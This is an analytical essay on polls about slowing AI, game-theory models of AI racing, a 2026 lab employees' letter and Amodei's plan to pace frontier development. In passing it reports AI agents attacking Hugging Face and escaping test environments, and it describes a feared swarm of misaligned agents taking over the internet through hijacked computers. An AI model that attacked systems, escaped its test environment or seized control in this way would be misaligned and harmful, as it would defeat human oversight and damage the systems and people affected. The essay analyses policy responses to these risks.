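The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a cautious approach to AI, paid YouGov to survey 1,001 voters on 18–21 July 2023. The institute announced in a press release that 72% wanted to slow AI down and only 8% wanted to speed it up, but the two numbers seem to come from different questions. According to AI Impacts, 12% chose faster development in the question that produced the 72%. The 8% comes from a question that respondents answered after reading short arguments, and 82% of them chose to go "slowly and deliberately". The apparent mistake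 barely changes the result, but it is a reason to check the original question before quoting a campaign's poll.

Other polls found higher or lower support, depending largely on the choices they offered. Two results in the table come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, described in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024).

| Poll in 2023 | What it asked | Answers |
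|---|---|---|
| Public First | Slow AI down, keep the same pace or accelerate? | 33% slow, 39% same, 11% accelerate |
| AIMS | Is the pace too fast, fine or too slow? | 49% too fast, 30% fine, 3% too slow |
| Rethink Priorities | Pause AI research? (after arguments from both sides) | 51% for, 25% against |
| YouGov | Pause some AI development for six months? | 56% for, 20% against |
| AIMS | The same pause, after arguments in favour | 69% for |
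| AI Policy Institute | Slow down or develop more quickly? | 72% slow, 12% more quickly |

When Public First offered the current pace as an option, more people chose it than chose slowing down. Including an option for undecided people also affects the results. In the YouGov poll in the table, 56% supported the six-month pause and 24% did not take a side. In another YouGov poll, almost everyone took a side and 80% supported the pause. Among those who took a side in the poll in the table, 74% were in favour (56 ÷ 76), so most of the difference disappears.

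Support for regulation in the AIMS survey is also hard to interpret. About 71% of respondents supported government regulation that slows AI development, but only 49% thought AI was developing too fast. At least 22% therefore supported such regulation without saying that AI was developing too fast. Some may have wanted regulation for its own sake and accepted the delay, and others may tend to agree with most survey statements.

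None of these questions measures belief in the race argument. People could answer "slow down" because they expected a machine to take their job, worried about their child's chatbot or thought Sam Altman was greedy. Those who blamed Altman's greed would disagree with Harris, since they thought a better chief executive would solve the problem. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, which could reflect belief in the trap or just a view that executives are dishonest.

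People can also come to want a halt for reasons unrelated to competition between developers. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports experiments in which participants who read about politicians using AI to deceive voters were significantly more likely to support a complete stop to the development and use of AI. Even without that information, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats in one control group supported a stop.

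No major poll in 2023 or since seems to have asked Americans what would happen if one leading AI company stopped for six months to test its model. People who accept the race argument would expect the company's rivals to carry on, and would think a rule for all the companies more useful than one company's restraint. The share of Americans who accept this argument about companies is therefore unknown, and it could be much smaller than the share who want AI to slow down.

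### Racing China

Pollsters have asked much more about the race between countries. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 36% of adults thought China was ahead in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% considered them about equal and 33% were not sure. Asked how important it was for the United States to lead, 43% said extremely or very important, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too important or not important at all. Adults aged 65 and over were far more likely than those under 30 to say it was extremely or very important (56% compared with 26%).

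The research organization RAND had drawn a stronger conclusion from a survey of 2,000 Americans in spring 2025. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reported that 72% rated American leadership in AI at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. RAND's answer to whether the public considered AI development a contest that America must win was "a resounding yes". But the survey question did not mention any trade-off, so people who rated leadership highly might still refuse to give up safety for it.

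Polls that do mention a downside get a different answer. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,040 Americans to choose between a careful, controlled approach and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. TIME reported that 75% of both Republicans and Democrats preferred the careful approach. The wording favoured that answer by describing the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries. In a second question, half of the voters wanted America to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted it to outpace China. Many voters thus saw the American lead as a way to end the race.

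Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes two surveys by the polling company Change Research. In March 2025, a majority preferred stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive, but a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. In April 2026, a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if these might give China the lead. In a March 2026 poll described by Jones (2026) in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, more people supported safeguards than thought it important for America to lead in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations that campaigns for responsible AI, paid for that poll.

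These preferences are compatible. The companies in the two-company game also want a lead, but they would rather both test than both rush. But each rushes when its rival does, whereas the majority in Change Research's 2026 poll accepted strict rules even at the risk of falling behind.

If these voters meant their answer, they do not see their country as trapped, because they think a country can gain something by restraining itself alone. They may think, as Harris argued about reckless releases, that rushing harms the country that does it. They may also doubt that America would lose its lead, since the question said only that it might.

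Americans most readily accept the race argument's claim that a rival will cheat. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, found that 74% did not trust China's Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI development, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. Even after considering the threat of Chinese leadership, only 33% of respondents wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. The project calls this a 14% increase over their first answer, which probably means the share rose 14 points from 19%. The same people answered before and after the prompt, and there was no control group, so some may have changed their answer because they could guess what the pollster was interested in.

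Distrust of China can support either faster AI development or an agreement with inspections. The research company Engagious held focus groups in July and August 2026 to test messages about AI risk. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that some conservative men feared that nothing would bind China if America regulated itself. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. They made the whole race argument, that one-sided restraint is useless and coordination is therefore needed, but about countries instead of companies. A few focus groups cannot show how common this reasoning is.

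People's trust in such an agreement may depend on what they already think of AI. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2025) found that people who considered AI beneficial and supported international cooperation placed more trust in many different bodies, including those of rival countries. People who are frightened of AI might therefore have less trust in an agreement, even if they are more eager for one.

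### Experiments with frames

Researchers can isolate the effect of an argument by randomly assigning people to read different messages, which an ordinary poll doesn't do. The closest thing to such a test of the race argument was a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe. Some participants read that America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. Others read one of two warnings that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other quoting the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. A control group read no article.

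All respondents then rated how far they agreed with investing more in military AI even if this worsened the race, and with cooperating with China even if America gave up some advantages. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that only the warning with the Musk quotation made a clear difference, lowering agreement with military investment by 27% without clearly increasing agreement with cooperation. Answers to the two policies were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, so many Americans already wanted both a lead and cooperation, as in Change Research's polls.

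The single effect is hard to interpret. Hawking's version contained the same warning about war and changed little, so the effect may have come from Musk's name, his wording, or chance. With three messages and two policies, the researchers made six comparisons. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Every participant, including those in the control group, also first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore compares responses to a race and cannot show how people react when they first learn of one.

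*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared the opinions of 815 online participants before and after they read articles about AI, excluding people who did badly on a reading test. Most read neutral descriptions of AI, either with or without language that treats it like a person, and this language made little or no difference to their opinions. But the 97 people who read articles about catastrophic risk, including a comparison of AI's power to that of nuclear weapons, changed their views substantially.

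When Senator Murphy claimed that ChatGPT had "decided to teach itself" chemistry, critics feared that such wording would mislead the public. The experiment suggests that the alarming content of a message matters more than whether it describes AI as a person, at least immediately after reading. Hou and colleagues point out that people hear this kind of language repeatedly in daily life, which could have an effect that a single session does not.

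Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from harms that AI already causes, as Venkatasubramanian feared. They showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three experiments. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, headlines about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. This is good evidence that such headlines don't distract individual readers, but it doesn't rule out Venkatasubramanian's concern, which was about lawmakers.

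Worry about extinction does not necessarily lead to political action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Three years of prominent warnings had not produced a mass movement, which the researchers attribute partly to a reluctance to think about death. The lead researcher works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to take AI risk seriously, so he had no obvious reason to play down the danger.

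People may find a concrete event more persuasive than a warning. In its first round of focus groups, Engagious used statements by Musk, Altman and Amodei to argue that catastrophic risks were real, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, it replaced the statements with an account of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and both groups found the catastrophic risks plausible. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, so the attack may not fully explain the difference. But if it does, "The AI Dilemma" used the less persuasive kind of evidence when it opened with insiders' worries and a survey of researchers.

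No published experiment seems to have tested the metacrisis or Moloch as a frame, though one would be easy to run. Researchers could give one group an article blaming AI risk on reckless executives, give a second group the same facts with Moloch as the culprit, and tell a third that AI, climate change and nuclear weapons share one cause. They could then ask each group whether a company should stop on its own, whether a law for all companies would help, and how much blame the executives deserve. The results would show whether presenting Moloch as the villain, as Boeree does, makes people readier to act, and whether it leads them to excuse executives too easily.

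### How many people the videos could have reached

The Center for Humane Technology reports 3.6 million views for "The AI Dilemma". If each view had come from a different American adult, the talk would have reached about 1.4% of the country's roughly 265 million adults. The real share must be lower, because some viewers were children or lived abroad, and others watched more than once. The same calculation gives small shares for other successful videos.

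| Video | Views | Largest possible share of American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Schmachtenberger's 2023 interview with Boeree | 265,000 | 0.1% |
| "The AI Dilemma" | 3.6 million | 1.4% |
| Trailer for *The AI Doc* (2026) | 5.8 million | 2.2% |
| Spartz's video with "murder" in the title | 10 million | 3.8% |

The figure for the trailer comes from The Philadelphia Inquirer. The audiences surely overlapped, since people who watch one video about dangerous AI tend to watch others.

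The 14-point rise in Pew's surveys corresponds to about 37 million adults (0.14 × 265 million), ten times the number of views of "The AI Dilemma". Even if every viewer had been an American adult who went from no particular concern to being mainly concerned, the talk would explain only a tenth of the rise. Many viewers must already have been worried when they chose a one-hour video about AI risk.

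Several of the appearances that reached larger audiences came too late to explain the rise in concern, which was over by early August 2023. Boeree's TED talk appeared that November, and Harris and Raskin spoke to Joe Rogan in December. These appearances may have helped to keep concern high, or given worried people an explanation of what they already felt, but Pew's question could not detect either effect.

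The talk could influence more people than watched it, however, because viewers talk to others. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research from the 1940s onwards which found that voters often form opinions more through conversation with people they respect than directly from the mass media. A teacher who watched the talk might have persuaded the rest of the staff. The Center for Humane Technology's private briefings could have had a larger effect of this kind, since one editor or television presenter reaches millions. The interview on NBC Nightly News alone may have had as many viewers as the video, and a much less self-selected audience.

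But the Center was not necessarily the source of everything those journalists later wrote. They were also reading the open letter, interviewing Hinton and watching Microsoft compete with Google. To measure the effect of the briefings, a researcher could compare how often journalists who attended and similar journalists who did not blamed competition for the danger. That would require the Center's guest list, which is unpublished.

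### "AI race", "Moloch" and "metacrisis"

The Center also says that its talk introduced "the AI race" into mainstream conversation, but the phrase is much older. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published "Racing to the Precipice", a mathematical model in which teams skimp on safety to finish an AI first. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines, made most of the race argument four years before "The AI Dilemma". In a section headed "AI race", it argued that such a race makes safety precautions and cooperation less likely, whether the race is real or only a story people tell, and it recommended global cooperation instead.

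The phrase had also spread beyond academic publications. In 2018 Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, published *AI Superpowers*, a bestseller about the contest between China and Silicon Valley. That year, GovAI found that Americans were slightly more likely to rate Chinese AI research as above average or the best in the world than they were to rate American research that way. GovAI suggested that media stories about China catching up might be the reason.

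Before 2023, "AI race" usually referred to a race between countries, and it still often does. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the China specialist Samm Sacks says this meaning is useful to lobbyists: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The AI Now Institute accuses technology companies of using the race with China to oppose competition law and privacy rules. A voter who heard about the "AI race" on the news may therefore have learned that companies need fewer rules, the opposite of what Harris wanted. Counting how often people use the phrase would mix the two arguments.

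No published comparison of searches for "AI race", "Moloch" and "metacrisis" seems to exist, though one would help show which words people remembered. Searches for "Moloch" would be hard to interpret because people also search for the god. Trippenbach and colleagues looked at related terms and found that searches for "AI extinction" remained extremely low even after the open letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides that followed conversations with chatbots.

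People in the communities that worry most about AI were familiar with the term "Moloch" but not "metacrisis". A member of the effective altruism movement asked on its discussion forum why people there had hardly engaged with Schmachtenberger's work, although he too was trying to prevent global catastrophes. One respondent called the concept suspicious. Another objected to the word "crisis" because people have had coordination problems throughout history. A third said the community already called this idea Moloch, and preferred problems with a clear, testable remedy, such as a better voting system. This respondent had also asked where to find a solid written introduction, and said they would probably not watch the videos even if they were good.

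## Two conclusions drawn from the race argument: coordinate, or win

People use the premise "if we stop, others will not" to argue for opposite policies. Harris and Tegmark conclude that the competitors must slow down together, while others conclude that America must win. The research institute LawAI describes the second group as reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 showed China was not far behind, that a country that doesn't race cannot win, and that losing would be a disaster.

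People who want to win the race can point to a Chinese company's plans as a reason to keep going. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence shortly afterwards, with over $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited his plan as a reason for America not to stop alone.

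### A disaster that hits both companies

In the original two-company game, rushing always earns a company one more point than testing. Now suppose that if one or both companies rush, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that takes 20 points from each company. Each then loses 2 points on average (0.1 × 20), even if only the other one rushed.

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
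| **A rushes** | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 2 by rushing, so A tests. If B rushes, A gets −1 by testing and 0 by rushing, so A rushes. Both outcomes, where both companies test or both rush, are stable because neither company gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

Promises are more useful here than in the original game, since a company that is confident enough that its rival will test has no reason to cheat. If B tests with probability p, A averages 3p − (1 − p) by testing and 2p by rushing, so A should test when p is above one half. If the chance of disaster rises to 20%, A needs to be only 25% confident that B will test.

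"If we stop, others will not" fits both games, because stopping alone is the worst outcome in each. The games differ in what a company would do if it knew its rival had stopped. In the original game it would carry on, so only a penalty can help, while in the new game it would stop too, so reliable inspections might be enough.

In the new game, A's restraint does not reduce the danger once B is rushing, which is reasonable if the disaster comes from whichever company finishes first. But suppose each rushing company independently adds a 10% risk. If both rush, the chance of disaster is 19% (1 − 0.9²), which lowers each company's average payoff by 3.8 points, to −1.8. A company that tests against a rusher still gets −1, so testing is the better choice whatever its rival does. Agents can escape from any careless company's test environment, so each additional racer probably adds some risk.

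Tegmark calls the contest a "suicide race", in which everybody loses if anybody's AI escapes control. In the new game, a lone rusher still beats its careful rival, 2 points to −1, but it would have scored 3 by testing. If the chance of disaster is 50%, the average loss is 10 points, and the lone rusher ends up with −6, worse off than if it had never entered the race. A critic in Current Affairs quoted Tegmark's phrase against Amodei's earlier idea of an "entente" of democracies that would use AI to gain the upper hand.

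The size of the prize matters as much as the danger. If beating a careful rival were worth 10 points instead of 4, a lone rusher would still have 8 after subtracting the expected loss, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the danger grows with the prize. A superintelligence that gave one country a decisive military advantage would have to outclass every army and every other AI, so losing control of it would be far worse than losing control of a weaker one. It would probably also have to improve very fast, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. Rival states might attack the data centres before it was ready, and the few people who controlled it could seize power at home.

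This is a strong reply to anyone who describes the prize as enormous and the danger as small. It does not prove that governments will cooperate because, as Katzke and Futerman accept, a government may fear defeat by a rival more than a loss of control.

Roussel and colleagues add that the competitors may not be equals. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how bad the catastrophe would be, how much the winner gains and how large the lead is. Both countries may pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but need to trust each other. In a fourth outcome, which the researchers call subversion, the leader pauses and the country behind races to overtake it. Some of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium, and the paper is not yet peer-reviewed. However, they show only that a moratorium can serve a country's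 own interest, and they concede that the room for one currently looks limited.

### The number of teams, their enmity and their knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams building AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its score is its skill minus its precaution, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's level of precaution is the probability that its AI is safe, so at 0.7 the AI has a 70% chance of being safe and otherwise causes a disaster.

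Each team also has a level of enmity towards the others. A team at 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team at 1 considers another team's success as bad as a disaster. Cutting precautions makes a team more likely to win but also makes its victory more likely to be a disaster, and teams with more enmity accept more of that risk.

The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when skill varies between 0 and 2. At that range, the largest possible difference in skill counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution.

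| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity makes the race more dangerous, and so do more teams in most cases. But more teams can make it safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. If skill varies between 0 and 4 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. The chance falls because only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

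More surprisingly, a team that doesn't know how good anyone is has less reason to gamble than one that sees a rival just behind it. The harmful knowledge is about skill, so inspectors could still build trust without making the race look closer if they confirmed that a company had done its safety tests but didn't reveal how close it was to a breakthrough. Armstrong and colleagues note that keeping everything secret can make an agreement harder to reach.

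When everyone's skill is known, the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 1, it takes precautions of 0.4. That level would double if its lead doubled or its enmity halved. People who want America to win can therefore argue that a bigger lead increases safety, and people who want an agreement can argue that better relations do. Both are right within the model, but a government may not be able to widen its lead and improve relations at the same time, because measures that hold a rival back also tend to make it more hostile. The rival will also try to close the gap.

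### How race talk can start a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the dangers of an actual race from those of the race narrative. Talk of a race can do harm even before a race exists, because it gives people a reason to start one.

In the game with a shared disaster, suppose each company thinks its rival is 60% likely to test. Testing is then worth 1.4 points on average and rushing 1.2, so both test. If months of headlines about a race lower that estimate to 40%, testing is worth 0.6 and rushing 0.8, so both start to rush, even though neither the technology nor the danger has changed. In the original game, the headlines would have made no difference because both companies would rush anyway.

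Technology companies have deliberately promoted talk of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings, according to a Transformer article based largely on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. In an essay against AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI".

The warning also applies to people who want coordination. When Harris tells an audience that no company will stop on its own, he gives every listener in the industry a reason to distrust the others. He would do less harm by adding evidence that many of them would stop if their rivals did. Some AI workers supplied such evidence in July 2026.

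### The employees' letter

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the public list of people who had signed a statement of that name by 28 July. There were 1,134 of them, three quarters from Anthropic or OpenAI, and they included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. By the next day there were more than 1,200, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

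In an open letter, employees of frontier AI labs wrote that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control it. They added that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, a request Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The Decoder pointed out that they did not ask for a pause. OpenAI supported the letter as a company, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

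The letter contains almost all of the race argument, and it comes from people who work at the competing laboratories. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, wrote that competition seemed to force the laboratories to minimize their work on catastrophic risks. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic had seen how the pace pressured the laboratories to cut corners on safety. Statements from named employees are better evidence than the anonymous friends Harris used to cite, although people who thought their employer was careful enough had less reason to sign.

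Some signatories saw the letter itself as a way to build trust. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the letter helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once people in China, America and the various laboratories saw that all the others wanted to slow down too. Harris had made this argument at TED. The argument fails in the original game, but works in the game with a shared disaster if the signatures make each company confident enough that the others would stop.

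The signatories disagreed about what should follow. Dawn Song of Meta thought the world might never need to use the tools, while Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called the industry's current course "insane and suicidal". Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted America to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. A person can therefore sign a letter about coordination and still want to win if coordination fails.

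Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the laboratories' position as a prisoner's dilemma. The signatories' comments fit a trust dilemma better, because many of them say they want to slow down if others do. It is unclear whether their employers would keep such an agreement.

### Anthropic's two decisions

Anthropic drew both conclusions within four months. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In June, according to Axios, it became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. In an essay on competition with China, Anthropic also argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander their advantage in computing power.

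The game with a shared disaster can explain both the February and June decisions, even though they look contradictory. A company that tests while its rival rushes gets −1, the worst result, and companies that test together get 3, the best. The exception for a company with a large lead also fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can be careful without losing the race.

But the new rule may never lead to a pause. Anthropic's rivals are usually close behind or ahead, and Anthropic itself decides whether its lead is significant. If every company adopted the same rule, each would wait for a lead that the others were trying to prevent. A company can stop alone for a short time, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, but it can recover from a short interruption far more easily than from a year's delay.

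### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* because AI was increasingly building its own successors and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to make AI safer.

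He disagreed with the signatories of the 2023 letter, who wanted a pause partly to write rules before the companies were ready to break them. He thought a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
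2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators would help most with a trust dilemma, because they could tell competitors that a company really was testing. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI as well. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported the proposal. Mark Zuckerberg did not support it. According to ETV Bharat, an Indian news outlet, he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and mentioned that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns. If Meta can delay a model by itself, competition leaves companies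 more freedom than the race argument suggests, at least for a single product.

The second step may break competition law, as Felstead (2026) had warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. Amodei accepted that some forms of coordination would need government support. Eight days before his essay, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter in which the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate. They thought coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

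Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting companies police themselves. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing the race down. An agreement that kept the companies in their current positions would benefit the leader. The leader's interest in such an agreement is a good reason to have a regulator set the pace, but it doesn't make a slower pace wrong.

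The plan's treatment of China has a deeper problem. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake America and its allies, so he supported restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment and stronger protection against model theft. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that he wants America to slow down and increase its lead at the same time. He expects subversion, the case in Roussel and colleagues' four-part model where the country behind keeps racing. The column argues that this country will stop racing when it fears a catastrophe more, and that taking away its chips will not make it more afraid.

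That is a slight overstatement, because in the same model a country that falls far enough behind has less hope of overtaking and so less reason to race. But the restrictions can reduce trust. The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American hegemony. A Chinese official who believes this will not expect America to keep its side of an agreement.

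Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what it means to lead. A slightly better model does not automatically produce a stronger army, which also needs factories, energy and allies. If AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, there would be little reason to assume that Americans still controlled it. Katzke and Futerman also link the prospect of such a large advantage to the danger of losing control.

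In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development. He still considered stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Amodei also defended Anthropic's attempt to start a race to the top. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which makes those companies more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but objects that Anthropic also races towards superintelligence to gain more influence, which makes its rivals race too. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field, and that a company in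 second place can still influence the others, though less strongly. The strategy is therefore worthwhile only if the improvement in safety exceeds the harm from the extra speed, and nobody has measured either.

### Trump, China and verification

President Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's September essay. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said nothing else would matter if China took the lead. Later that month, CBS News reported, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

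His conclusion follows from his assumptions. If the danger is a hoax, the expected loss from a disaster is zero and the players are back in the original game. If the winner gets everything, the prize is also much larger than 4 points. A critic who wants to persuade him has to dispute one of these beliefs, because telling him that China will not stop only supports his policy.

Yet his government took two small steps that could help an agreement later. On 25 September it announced a channel with China for sharing information about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue between the two countries on AI, with the next exchange due by November. Four days later Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force. Neither step limits how fast anyone develops AI. The incident channel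 could still help bring about an agreement, since a government that learns how a rival's AI agents escaped may become more worried about its own.

Any real limit on AI would need reliable verification. The New Indian Express compares AI with nuclear testing, where the 1963 treaty left underground tests legal because outsiders could not reliably detect them. Satellites could later count missiles under the SALT agreements, which Amodei takes as a model for a speed limit on AI. But from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks like one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the building could tell the difference. Rivals have allowed such access before, when America and the Soviet Union admitted each other's inspectors to missile factories under their 1987 treaty, but inspectors could take a laboratory's secrets much more easily than a missile.

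### "Race to the bottom" without Moloch

None of the 70 public comments on the employees' letter contains "Moloch", "metacrisis" or "multipolar trap". Several signatories write about a race, two of them about a race to the bottom. Mathieu Lariviere of Meta calls reducing the risks "fundamentally a coordination problem". Amodei contrasts a race to the bottom with a race to the top. These are ordinary terms in economics and AI policy, and many of the people who used them had seen the competition firsthand.

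Some of them had surely read Alexander's essay, so the missing word does not rule out his influence. But Amodei had been working on AI risk since 2016, and Armstrong and colleagues' model is even older. The signatories and Amodei could easily have reached the argument without Schmachtenberger, Harris or Boeree.

A few comments come closer to the larger theory. Toby Scales of Google did not want the demands of capital markets alone to shape AI, and Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wanted a path through a "narrow corridor" that would keep any one actor from owning the future. Drago's worry resembles Harris's fear of concentrated power, but he did not connect it with ecological collapse or nuclear war. Ullas Gargi of Meta did mention another global danger, the hole in the ozone layer, citing it as an inspiring example of a problem that governments had solved with a treaty.
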